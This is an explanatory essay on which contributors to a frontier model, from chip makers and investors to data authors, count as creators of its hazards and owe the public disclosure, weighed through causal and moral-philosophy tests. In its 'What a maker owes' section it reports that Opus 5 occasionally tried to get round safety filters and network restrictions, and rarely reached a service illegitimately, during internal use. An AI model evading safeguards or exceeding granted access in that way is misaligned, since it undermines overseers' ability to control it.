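# Which Contributors to Frontier AI Development Count as Creators of Its Hazards

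## The question and the parties that build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The frontier developer is the firm that designs the model, trains it and decides whether to release it. Writers on AI governance often hold that the developer owes the public a candid account of the model's dangers, commonly because it made the model. But no firm makes a frontier model alone. Chip makers, cloud companies, investors, academic researchers, writers of free software, data owners and the developer's own employees all contribute. Which of them, if any, share the developer's duty is a question of ethics and partly of law, and much of the answer depends on what counts as making a model.

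### One model, from chips to release

Many companies contribute to a frontier model such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in late July 2026. Anthropic (2026) names three families of chip on which it trains and runs its Claude models: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. The chip designers rely on other firms in turn. Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025), in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, traced the suppliers of a rival product, OpenAI's ChatGPT. Nvidia designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to others, chiefly TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of AI chips. TSMC buys its most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML, their only producer. Nvidia has also reported 259 companies as sources of the tantalum, tin and gold in its chips.

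Chips need buildings, power and networks, and Anthropic mostly rents these. Its stock-market prospectus of October 2026 names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main cloud suppliers and discloses deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic wrote its own software to decide which job runs on which supplier's chips. Computing cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. So the cloud companies mainly supply computing for making and improving models, and only secondarily for selling access to them.

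Some of the money comes from the same firms. Google committed $10 billion in cash in April 2026 and will add $30 billion if Anthropic hits performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft have also invested. In a more unusual arrangement, Broadcom, a chip company, is both supplier and lender in a single contract. It leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and will accept up to $42 billion of the rent as interest-bearing notes instead of cash, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

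Published methods and free software are harder to trace, because no invoice records them. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design used in most large language models, in a 2017 paper. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how one organisation, or even one researcher, once built a model from end to end, and how the field came to rely on other people's work. Open datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, spared researchers from gathering their own. Later techniques let them adapt models that others had trained.

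Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 reports training data of more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. Some of this came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from collections on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share code, models and data. Anthropic licensed some datasets from rightsholders and obtained others privately. Its own crawler gathered pages from March 2024 to July 2026. The data also includes chats from users who gave permission, synthetic text and images generated by other AI models, and material from physical texts that Anthropic acquired.

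Every stage involves labour, though it is most visible near the end. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the company trained the model further after its first pass through the data so that it would behave as an assistant in line with a written statement of values. Workers Anthropic engages through data-work platforms compare answers, judge their safety and try to provoke bad ones. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests before release, and outside bodies ran others. One of these was the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that examines advanced models.

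### What a maker owes

After testing Opus 5, Anthropic chose to treat it as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic added safeguards and judged the remaining catastrophic risk to be low but not negligible. This counts as a hazard even if no harm follows, because a hazard is a source of possible serious harm, here a frontier model or the process of training and running it. The definition includes the process because a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it. During internal use by Anthropic's staff, monitors detected Opus 5 occasionally trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to reach a service illegitimately. These attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

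A contributor is any party whose input helps a frontier model exist, whatever that party knows or intends. The term does not imply blame. It covers both Amazon and someone who once explained bicycle repair on a public forum that a crawler later collected.

A disclosure duty is an obligation to tell others about a hazard, and such duties differ greatly in strength. If a walker notices that a footbridge is rotten, most people would agree that she should tell someone who can close it, at least if she can do so easily. She doesn't have to inspect other bridges or come back later to check the repair. The company that built the bridge has to do much more. It should have been checking the timber all along, and it should put up a warning sign without being asked, update the sign when the danger changes, and pay for all this itself.

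The company has a creator-level disclosure duty, which requires it to investigate the hazard, tell those exposed without being asked, keep the warning up to date and bear the cost of doing so. The two duties differ most in whether staying ignorant is a failure. If the walker never looks down, she has nothing to report and has not failed in her duty, whereas a builder who never looks has already failed. A party with only the weaker duty can therefore, unlike a creator, limit what it has to disclose by avoiding learning much about the hazard.

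### Making a hazard and knowing about one

The footbridge example distinguishes two grounds for a duty to disclose a hazard, having made it and knowing about it. For some contributors to a frontier model, only one of these grounds applies. Both apply to the developer, so it is easy to assume that whatever the developer owes, it owes for both reasons. The table below provisionally treats helping to design the model as having made the hazard.

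| | Knows about the hazard | Does not know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to design the model | The frontier developer, which shapes the model and runs the tests | An engineer who wrote one part of the training system and never saw the results of the danger tests |
| Contributes without designing | A cloud provider that understands what its customer is building | An author whose book went into the training data without her knowledge |

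The provisional definition of making is open to dispute, and that dispute is the main subject here. If any input counts as making, the bottom row merges into the top one, and the author joins the developer as a maker of the hazard. If making requires control of the whole design, the engineer drops out of the top row, perhaps leaving only the firm and its leadership.

The cloud provider's place in the table needs some care, because only knowledge of the hazard gives it a duty to warn. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much computing it needs, as Forlini reported. From this commercial knowledge, a cloud company could infer that a very large training run was under way, but not that the resulting model would help a novice make a weapon. For that it would need test results. Cloud companies can read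 what developers publish, and these three use Anthropic's models themselves, but they may still know little about the hazard.

An outside tester is the clearest case of a party that knows about a model without having helped make it. The UK AI Security Institute examined Opus 5's hacking ability and conduct but supplied nothing needed to create the model, so it is not a contributor. Any duties it has to the public come from what it learned and from its role as a public body.

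At the opposite extreme, the structure of the supply chain often keeps contributors ignorant. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out that the parties may be unaware of one another and may never have decided to work together. Each may understand little about firms even one or two steps away, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". Claude is well beyond that horizon for a company that smelts tin for a chip factory.

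### One company in several places

A company can have more than one of these roles, and Google is the best example. It designs the TPUs on which Anthropic trains some of its models, and it rents out computing as a cloud provider. Alongside the April investment, it agreed to provide five gigawatts of computing power over five years, with access to as many as a million TPUs, according to The Next Web. Google also owns part of Anthropic and develops Gemini, which competes with Claude for the same business customers. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, as a way of selling TPUs.

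Google is the frontier developer of Gemini. It also contributes to Claude in three roles, and it is hard to say whether those roles together make it a creator of Claude's hazards. A chip designer with no other stake could claim to know little about what frontier models do, but Google can hardly claim this because it builds and tests such models itself. Still, Google learns about the general kind of hazard from Gemini, not about Claude in particular. It is also unclear whether one division's knowledge should be attributed to another that only signs leases.

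*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) gives the widest view of how common such overlaps are. The researchers searched the public web for news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 model developers. A language model then extracted every relationship the documents described, including supply, investment and partnership. After filtering, the map holds 4,520 actors, most of them companies, and 37,472 links between them from November 2022 to October 2026. The researchers checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. Of these, 45 matched their sources on every point, one had a wrong detail, and four had sources that were no longer available.

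Google has the most links, 1,345, ahead of Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because the researchers counted DeepMind, Gemini and the parent company Alphabet under Google. The overlap of roles does not depend on that choice. Anthropic and Google appear together in 44 of the 48 months, with investment reported in 40 of them, supply in 34 and partnership in 24. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48.

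The best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80% of all ties between companies. That share is highest in computing and hardware, at about 86%, and is 71% in data. Cen and colleagues rank TSMC as the company furthest upstream, meaning that it supplies the most to others relative to what it receives.

These figures count reported ties, so they miss private deals and can give a press release about a small pilot project as much weight as a contract for a million chips. Coverage is also most thorough around model developers, because the search started from them. Cen and colleagues think that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. The market shares that Muldoon and colleagues collected also suggest this. They put Nvidia's share of top-end AI chips at 80–95%, and the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at two thirds of the cloud capacity that advanced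 training requires. The map also leaves out individual people, such as engineers and the writers whose work was scraped, which is a more awkward gap for a question about responsibility.

### Four tests, and what depends on them

Nearly everyone in the industry contributes to frontier models in some way, so contribution alone cannot identify a model's creators. Four tests can help distinguish them from other contributors: control over design, specificity, knowledge, and shared aim. A party has control over design if it decides what the model will be able to do and how to make it safe. Its contribution is specific if it made the input for this model rather than selling a general-purpose good to anyone. The knowledge test depends on what the party knew, or should have found out, about the hazard when it contributed. A party shares the aim if it intends the model to be built and joins in the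 plan to build it.

A narrow answer and a wide one both have drawbacks. If the developer is the only creator, every other contributor has at most the walker's duty, which lapses when speaking is expensive. A cloud company that spoke up might lose a customer worth tens of billions of dollars and lower the value of its own shares in that customer. Silence is already normal in these relationships. Muldoon and colleagues found that many firms in the supply chain treat even the identity of their suppliers as a strategic secret. Rijo noted that when Anthropic published its contracts with its backers, the chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's investment and the units of capacity tied to Amazon's were blacked out. If a supplier found a sign of danger that the developer had missed or hidden, the public might never hear of it.

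If every contributor were a creator, each of the 259 companies that sold metal for Nvidia's chips would have to investigate Claude, warn the public about it and keep the warning current, and so would the person who wrote about bicycle repair. Almost none of them could do it. The few that could, such as the large cloud companies, could point to thousands of other creators, and each might reasonably assume that somebody closer to the model had already given the warning. This is a form of what philosophers call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for an outcome that many parties produced together. A duty spread that widely may in practice bind no one, including the developer, which could describe itself as one of several thousand contributors.

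## How much each party causes

Some contributors to a frontier model do far more than others, but a developer that describes itself as one of several thousand contributors is counting them all equally, with a tin smelter given the same weight as the firm that trained the model. Stating the difference precisely requires a measure of causal contribution, which is how much a party's act helps bring about an outcome, regardless of fault. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several measures, which disagree even about very small cases.

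Suppose there are only six parties. Developer D wants to train a model. Two chip makers, Ash and Birch, could each supply all the chips D needs, and three investors have each offered the same sum. Training goes ahead only if D acts, at least one chip maker supplies the chips, and at least two investors pay. All six do their part, and D trains the model. The hazard is the model itself, so the outcome to explain is the model's existence, not any harm someone later does with it.

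### The but-for test

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Applying the test means removing one party at a time and leaving the others as they were. Without D, there is no model. Without Ash, Birch still supplies the chips, and without any one investor, the other two still pay enough, so D is the only cause under this test.

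That account is incomplete, because the chips plainly mattered. If both chip makers had refused, D would have had nothing to train on. Yet Ash and Birch can each truthfully say that their own refusal would have changed nothing, which is the reasoning behind replaceability as an excuse. Law teachers make the same point with two hunters who fire at the same moment, each with a shot that would have blinded the victim by itself. Under the but-for test, neither hunter caused the injury. Courts have been unwilling to accept such results. West notes in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* that Scottish judges have sometimes relaxed the test because it can be harsh, for example by asking only whether the defendant made a material contribution.

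Whether one party counts as a cause can also depend on what another does. If one of three investors pulls out, the other two become but-for causes of the model, even though they pay the same amount as they would have otherwise.

The test also includes too many parties. The model would not exist if the grandmother of D's founder had never been born, but nobody thinks she made it. So even a party that passes the test may bear little responsibility.

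### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a broader test in 1959, which the legal scholar Richard Wright later developed in detail. It is called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, X is a cause of Y if X belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together enough for Y, but would not have been enough without X.

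In the example, D, Ash and any two investors are enough to produce the model. Without Ash, that set is no longer enough, so Ash is a cause. There are six such sets, because there are two chip makers and three possible pairs of investors. D belongs to all six sets, each investor to four and each chip maker to three. Every party belongs to at least one set, so all six parties are causes. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) illustrates the test with three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have managed it. Each walker belongs to two of the three sufficient pairs, as each investor would if only the money mattered.

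This matches common sense much better, but it depends heavily on what "sufficient" means. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates the problem with a case that Wright also discusses. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. David's shot killed her, yet poisoned tea and a person who drinks it look like a sufficient set of conditions for a death, and Claire's act is a necessary part of that set. Wright answered that the set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect, which she wasn't. Halpern replies that the shorter set is just as sufficient, because Pamela dies whether or not she lives long enough for the poison to work. If that condition is added, it is also hard to know which others to include. The set might also need to specify that Pamela had no natural immunity and that nobody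 gave her an antidote.

The same difficulty would arise in a data centre. Suppose Birch delivers its chips, but D leaves them in their boxes and trains the whole model on Ash's. Birch's chips contributed nothing to the training, but D, Birch and two investors still look like a sufficient set, because D would have unpacked those chips if Ash's had not arrived. Halpern solves this by writing down an explicit causal model, with a variable for each relevant event and an equation for how each event depends on the others. Once "Birch's chips arrive" and "Birch's chips run the training" are separate variables, the idle chips no longer count as a cause.

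A chip maker that promised to step in if Ash failed, and never had to, is not a cause of the model. Braham and van Hees describe two assassins, one of whom poisons the victim while the other resolves to shoot only if the poisoning doesn't happen. The second assassin's plan guarantees a death, so applying the NESS test to plans would make him a cause. Braham and van Hees conclude that the test works only for acts that people actually perform.

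Whether a party is a cause can also depend on what options the other parties had. Halpern takes an example from Wright in which one defendant releases 15 units of effluent and another releases 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. If the larger polluter could only release all 15 units or nothing, the smaller one could not have made a difference and is not a cause. If the larger polluter could have released 4 units, the smaller one's 13 would have been needed to cause the injury, so it is a cause. The same reasoning applies if a training run costs $14 billion and one investor puts in $15 billion and another $13 billion. Investors can usually choose how much to pay, so the smaller investor counts as a cause. If the larger contributor is instead a supplier that must deliver a whole cluster of chips or none, the smaller contributor may not be a cause.

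### Degrees of responsibility

NESS only determines whether a party is a cause, so it treats D the same as each investor. To preserve the difference between them, Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, defined a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make that cause decisive. Anything that is not a cause has degree zero. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter's degree is 1.

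D is decisive without any change, so k = 0 and its degree is 1. Ash becomes decisive if Birch refuses, which is one change, so k = 1 and Ash's degree is 1/2. Birch's degree is 1/2 for the same reason. An investor becomes decisive if one other investor declines, so an investor's degree is also 1/2.

These degrees are not shares of a fixed total. They add up to 3.5 in the example, and in a 6–5 election each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. So a contributor cannot cite another's high degree as a reason to lower its own. But the degree shrinks quickly where contributions are plentiful. In a 1001–0 election each voter has a degree of 1/501, and someone who wrote one web page among the trillions of words in a training set would have a degree of almost zero.

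Halpern later called the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and listed alternatives. One uses 1/2 to the power k, so that the degree falls faster. Another gives some parties more weight than others, although someone then has to choose the weights. He also mentions experiments in which people assigned responsibility roughly as the original formula predicts, and later work suggesting that people also consider how many ways a party could become decisive. That refinement would separate Ash from the investors, because Ash becomes decisive only if Birch refuses, while an investor becomes decisive if either of two others declines.

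Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a party should expect given what it believes before it acts. In their example, ten marksmen fire, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have zero, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose Ash is certain that D and the investors will go ahead and thinks there is a 60% chance that Birch will supply. Ash's degree of blame for the model is then 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.7. The calculation can also use what Ash should have believed after proper enquiries. The formula therefore includes knowledge, but Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative courses of action, both of which they say moral judgement needs.

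### Dividing the whole into shares

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, does produce shares that add up to one. Economists use it to divide the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the parties arrive one at a time, in random order, and give the whole credit to whichever party's arrival first makes the model possible. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In symbols:

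share of party i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every group that leaves out party i, |S| is the number of parties in the group, and n is the number of parties overall. The value v is 1 if a group can produce the model and 0 if it can't.

Six parties can arrive in 6! = 720 orders. Ash completes the set only if D and at least two investors have already arrived and Birch has not.

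- With D and exactly two investors ahead of Ash, there are 3 possible pairs of investors, 6 orders for the three parties ahead and 2 for the two behind, making 36.
- With D and all three investors ahead of Ash, there are 24 orders for the four parties ahead, and only Birch comes behind.

That makes 60 orders out of 720, so Ash's share is 1/12, and Birch's is the same. An investor completes the set if D, exactly one other investor and at least one chip maker are ahead. This happens in 48 orders with one chip maker ahead and 48 with both, so each investor's share is 96/720, or 2/15. Together, the two chip makers and three investors complete the set in 408 orders. D completes it in the remaining 312, so its share is 13/30, or about 43%.

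The result looks reasonable. D has the largest share by far, and investors rank above chip makers because a smaller fraction of them is in reserve (one in three, compared with one in two). *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) takes a similar approach to blame, first defining how blameworthy a group is and then apportioning the blame to its members.

If a third chip maker, Cedar, also supplies chips and is as willing and able as the others, Ash's share falls from 8.3% to 3.1%, although Ash has sold the same chips to the same customer for the same purpose. Ash now completes the set in only 156 of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven parties, because both its rivals have to arrive later. The chip makers' combined share also falls, from 16.7% to 9.3%. The difference goes to D and the investors, though none of them has done anything new. D's share rises to 46.4% and each investor's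 to 14.8%. Chockler and Halpern's measure has a milder form of the same problem, since Ash's degree drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

Researchers on the University of Bern's *Graded Causation* project regard this pattern as a problem for any theory that ties responsibility to degrees of causation. If each additional supplier reduces the responsibility of the rest, a firm could reduce its own by encouraging competitors to join. The formula measures how much a venture needs a given party, and a venture needs Ash less when Cedar is around. That is a sensible basis for setting Ash's price, but it is much less clear why Ash should owe less to someone exposed to the model because Cedar exists.

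### Whether causation comes in degrees

Other formulas give different shares. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) derive a generalised form of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, from the NESS test. The ordinary index counts the groups that a party would make sufficient by joining, instead of counting orders of arrival. D would make 12 groups sufficient, each chip maker 4, and each investor 6, for a total of 38 across all parties. D's share is therefore 12/38, or about 32%, compared with 43% under the Shapley value. Each chip maker gets about 11% and each investor about 16%.

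The facts of the six-party example don't determine which of these is D's true share, and some philosophers doubt that there is one. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that when people talk of causing something more or less, they can always be understood to mean something else that clearly comes in degrees. In the example, this could be how many substitutes a party has or how much it paid, among other things. They also argue that no single quantity could fill every role that degrees of causation are supposed to fill.

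*Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2021) takes the opposite side and points out how much everyday thought relies on a graded notion of causation. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman took a middle position in 2016, rejecting degrees of causation but accepting degrees of causal contribution. Company ownership is similar, in that a person either is or isn't an owner, but one owner can have a larger stake than another. However, a share register records the size of each owner's stake, and nothing comparable exists for causes.

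The disagreement between formulas doesn't refute Demirtas or Kaiserman, since early thermometers also disagreed even though temperature is real. But physicists eventually had independent ways to tell which thermometer was better, whereas people usually check a measure of causation by whether its results seem intuitively right. The dispute matters less than one might expect for the question of who owes the public a warning, because even someone who believes in degrees of causation can deny that moral responsibility is proportionate to them, as Demirtas does in *Moral Responsibility is Not Proportionate to Causal Responsibility*.

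### Shares of spending and of progress

Figures from real accounts look more solid. In early 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a breakdown of spending by MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. The first two are Chinese companies that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares. The Anthropic figures are less reliable because they rest on press reports of the company's projections near the end of 2025.

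| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |

Computing's share of Anthropic's costs can change for reasons that have nothing to do with making models, so a share of about 70% does not mean that the suppliers of computing did about 70% of the work of making Claude. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, and computing made up roughly 53% of them. Even allowing for differences between the two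 sets of accounts, it would be strange to conclude from the lower share that chips had become less of a cause of Claude, because Anthropic was using far more of them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone at nearly $10 billion.

The same happens further up the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component costs of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in 2026, but the chips needed both memory and a processor at both dates.

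A table of spending also leaves some contributors out. It omits investors because it doesn't record where the money came from. If it did, they would account for nearly everything a loss-making company spends beyond its revenue. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer but has a share of zero, because developers paid nothing for the idea. It is also hard to tell which spending belongs to a particular model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about a tenth went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A cloud company that hosted only the experiments would have no share if only the final run were counted, though OpenAI might have been unable to do that run without the experiments' results.

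One could instead try to divide the progress itself between more computing and better methods. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) credits growth in computing with "much of the progress in AI so far", which is probably right but doesn't give a specific share. A specific share is hard to assign because the two inputs multiply. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the speed of capability research as the productivity of the research multiplied by a power of the computing devoted to it. With Gan's illustrative power of one half, halving the computing cuts the speed to about 71% of what it was. If either factor were zero, there would be no progress, so in one sense each is responsible for the whole.

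Figures for a related quantity show how much the choice of method matters. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series reports that the number of AI agents the world's chips can run grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Other changes must have supplied the remaining factor of about 1.8. Applying the growth in computing first raises the number of agents from 1 to 2.6 times its starting level, which is 44% of the total increase. Applying it last raises the number from about 1.8 to 4.6 times that level, which is 79%. Both calculations are correct. The Shapley value averages them to get 62%, but that is a convention for splitting a product, and no further measurement of the chips could confirm it.

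### Who is in the chain

Causal measures are most useful for deciding whether a party is part of the causal chain at all. NESS does this better than but-for, which would exclude both Ash and Birch because the hazard would still have arisen if only one of them had been absent. NESS also excludes some parties, if the events are described in enough detail. If Birch's chips stayed in their boxes, for example, Birch was not a cause and so cannot be a creator of the hazard.

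Ranking the remaining parties is a separate problem. Suppose that Ash and Birch both design their chips and have the same foundry make them, as most real designers rely on TSMC. Without the foundry there would be no chips and therefore no model, so the foundry is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley values are now as follows.

| | Original six parties | With Cedar added | With the foundry added instead |
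|---|---|---|---|
| Developer D | 43.3% | 46.4% | 31.9% |
| Each chip maker | 8.3% | 3.1% | 5.2% |
| Each investor | 13.3% | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Foundry | – | – | 31.9% |

The foundry and D score exactly the same, and they also tie on the but-for test, NESS, the degree of responsibility and the Penrose–Banzhaf index. They tie because each is indispensable and the measures depend only on which combinations of parties are enough to produce the model. No formula based only on those combinations can reflect that D decided what the model would be able to do and how to make it safe, while the foundry etched silicon to its customers' designs and may never have heard of D.

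In Halpern's framework, a modeller can rank some states of the world as more normal than others and look for causes among the abnormal ones. This explains why people call a dropped match the cause of a forest fire and don't mention the oxygen. A foundry that makes chips for anyone who orders them could likewise count as background. But what counts as normal depends partly on law, custom and moral expectations, so the modeller has to judge how a foundry ought to behave before calculating anything. Halpern acknowledges the worry that this gives the modeller too much discretion, since they could rule out almost any cause by choosing a convenient ranking.

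Deciding which parties to list requires a similar judgement. Braham and van Hees discuss a neighbour who promises to water someone's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. The Queen of England didn't water it either, and a test that counts the neighbour's omission as a cause will also count hers unless she is left out of the model. The same problem arises with a government that could have banned D's training run but didn't. If it replaces the foundry on the list, it too gets 31.9%. Whether it belongs there depends on whether anyone had reason to expect a ban.

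Braham and van Hees's account of moral responsibility requires that a party caused the outcome, chose its conduct freely and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They assume that everyone knows what each combination of acts would lead to, which is seldom true in a supply chain. Beckers also requires that the party was aware, in some form, of the possible moral consequences. An author whose book a crawler collected may well pass the NESS test, because some collection of text was large enough only with her book in it. But she didn't choose to contribute to a model and may have had no way to prevent it. Ash knew who its customer was, signed the contract and could have turned the order down.

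## When a causal contribution makes a party morally answerable

Ash could have turned the order down, but that alone does not settle whether it must answer for D's model. A causal contribution is also a moral one when the party must answer for the outcome, which here would mean owing the public something because the model exists. Philosophers and legal theorists give several accounts of when a party must answer for an outcome, and they disagree most about suppliers.

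In the most ordinary case, Ash sells chips to D, knowing they will be used to train a frontier model. Ash has no say in what the model will do, and would just as readily sell the chips to a weather service.

### Later agents who choose freely

Hart and Honoré, who proposed the idea behind the NESS test, also thought that a later person's choice can end an earlier person's responsibility. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, sets out their conditions. The later act must be free, deliberate and informed, the later person must be exploiting a situation that the earlier one created, and the two must not be acting in concert. In a forest fire example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, a breeze that spreads the fire is a mere circumstance, but a person who pours petrol on the flames is an intervening agent.

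Under this rule, Ash is not responsible for what D did with the chips, because D chose freely and knew more about the result than Ash did. The rule makes an exception for parties acting in concert, so if Ash and D had planned the model together, D's choice would not relieve Ash of responsibility for it.

The same rule might also excuse D. If a customer deliberately uses the model to make a weapon, D becomes the earlier party whose responsibility ends. But the rule doesn't excuse D for the model's existence, because D makes the last choice that leads to it. So anyone who uses the rule to excuse suppliers needs to say which outcome they mean.

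*Novus Actus and Beyond* also argues that the rule fits court decisions badly. In one case, a police officer fired at a suspect and killed the person the suspect was using as a human shield. The shot was voluntary and careless enough to make the police liable in a civil case, yet it didn't relieve the suspect of responsibility for the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* partly explains such results by saying that people bear more risk for what others do when they gave them a reason to do it than when they merely gave them an opportunity. Chips give D an opportunity, while conditional money, such as Google's promised further investment in Anthropic, also gives a reason, though in that case mainly to earn more revenue.

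### Doing harm and enabling it

The philosopher Philippa Foot instead distinguished between starting a harmful sequence and letting one continue, as Woollard (2024) explains in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*. Someone can let a sequence continue by failing to stop it or by removing an obstacle that would have held it back. Foot called removing the obstacle "enabling" and counted it as merely allowing harm, even though it takes an action.

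Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), treat enabling harm as a category separate from doing and allowing it. Woollard (2019) discusses their examples in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*. Sue does harm if she pushes a cart down a hill and it injures Bill. She allows harm if the cart is already rolling and she doesn't put a rock in its way. She enables harm if she removes a rock that is already in the way, because her action is relevant but no complete causal process runs from her to Bill's injuries. Nearly everyone agrees that pushing the cart is doing harm and that standing back is allowing it, whatever Sue knew. People disagree about removing the rock, and they are more likely to think Sue did harm if she knew Bill would be badly hurt and she could easily have left the rock alone.

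Ash supplies something instead of taking something away, so its case isn't much like Sue's. But Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, also counts supplying the means of harm as enabling. His example is a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its people. He and Øverland regard knowingly providing the means as a particularly bad way to contribute. Ash's sale has the same structure, although chips have many more harmless uses than arms.

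It is less clear what makes D a doer. In simple physical cases, Barry and Øverland look for a transfer or release of energy between the person and the harm. In a data centre, that test would more readily count the electricity company as a doer than the chief executive who approved the training run. Barry and Øverland didn't intend the test for such cases, and Woollard argues it is too narrow, because a bank transfer or a new law can also be part of an unbroken sequence. She also thinks ownership can matter. In her example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, and his own car would stop it. If Bob drives the car away, Woollard says he does harm to Victor rather than merely enabling it.

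Barry and Øverland conclude that an enabler must sacrifice more to protect people under threat than someone who merely allowed the harm, but less than someone who did it. This suggests that Ash's duty to protect people from a hazard is stronger than that of the walker at the footbridge and weaker than the builder's. Their reason is that an enabler normally leaves someone worse off than if the enabler had been absent. That reason doesn't apply if Birch would have supplied the same chips anyway. Barry still holds contributors responsible in such cases. If ten people each tip waste into a river and any five loads would have killed Sally downstream, he thinks all ten must answer for her death.

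Not everyone accepts a middle category. Some philosophers follow Foot, and others think many cases of enabling are as bad as doing harm. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling is harder to justify than allowing, partly because people reasonably rely on certain obstacles staying in place. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject the whole ranking and believe that doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes.

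### Accomplices who may make no difference

Complicity is responsibility for knowingly taking part in or helping with a wrong that someone else commits. It may not apply to Ash, because D may do nothing wrong if it trains the model carefully and warns people about it. Hiding what its tests found would be a wrong, and Ash could be complicit in that. Even if D does nothing wrong, theories of complicity are useful because they explain how one party can answer for another's acts.

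In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) argues that an accomplice need not make any difference to the outcome. His main example is a group of American government lawyers who wrote memoranda after 2001 defending the abusive interrogation of detainees. Many of the abuses would probably have happened without them, but Kutz still considers the lawyers morally tainted. He also discusses a man named Larkin, who overheard a plan to rob a liquor store and went to keep watch outside without telling the burglars. Larkin came too late to help, but Kutz thinks he would have been an accomplice had he arrived on time, even if he had never needed to shout a warning. For Kutz, accomplices share a state of mind directed at both their own conduct and the other person's.

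Kutz developed this view in his 2000 book *Complicity*, where he discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of aircrew took part, and he argues that no ordinary crew member made a difference to the result, but each joined in a shared plan. On this view, contributors who join D's project are more answerable than those who don't. An investor who wants the model built has joined the project. Ash may not have, since it would be just as willing to sell to a weather service.

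Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, replies that complicity is always causal. Accomplices make their difference through the principal, the person who commits the wrong. Someone who hires a hitman causes a death, but only the hitman kills. Gardner points out that many other verbs, including "torture" and "coerce", also describe things nobody can do merely by getting another person to do them.

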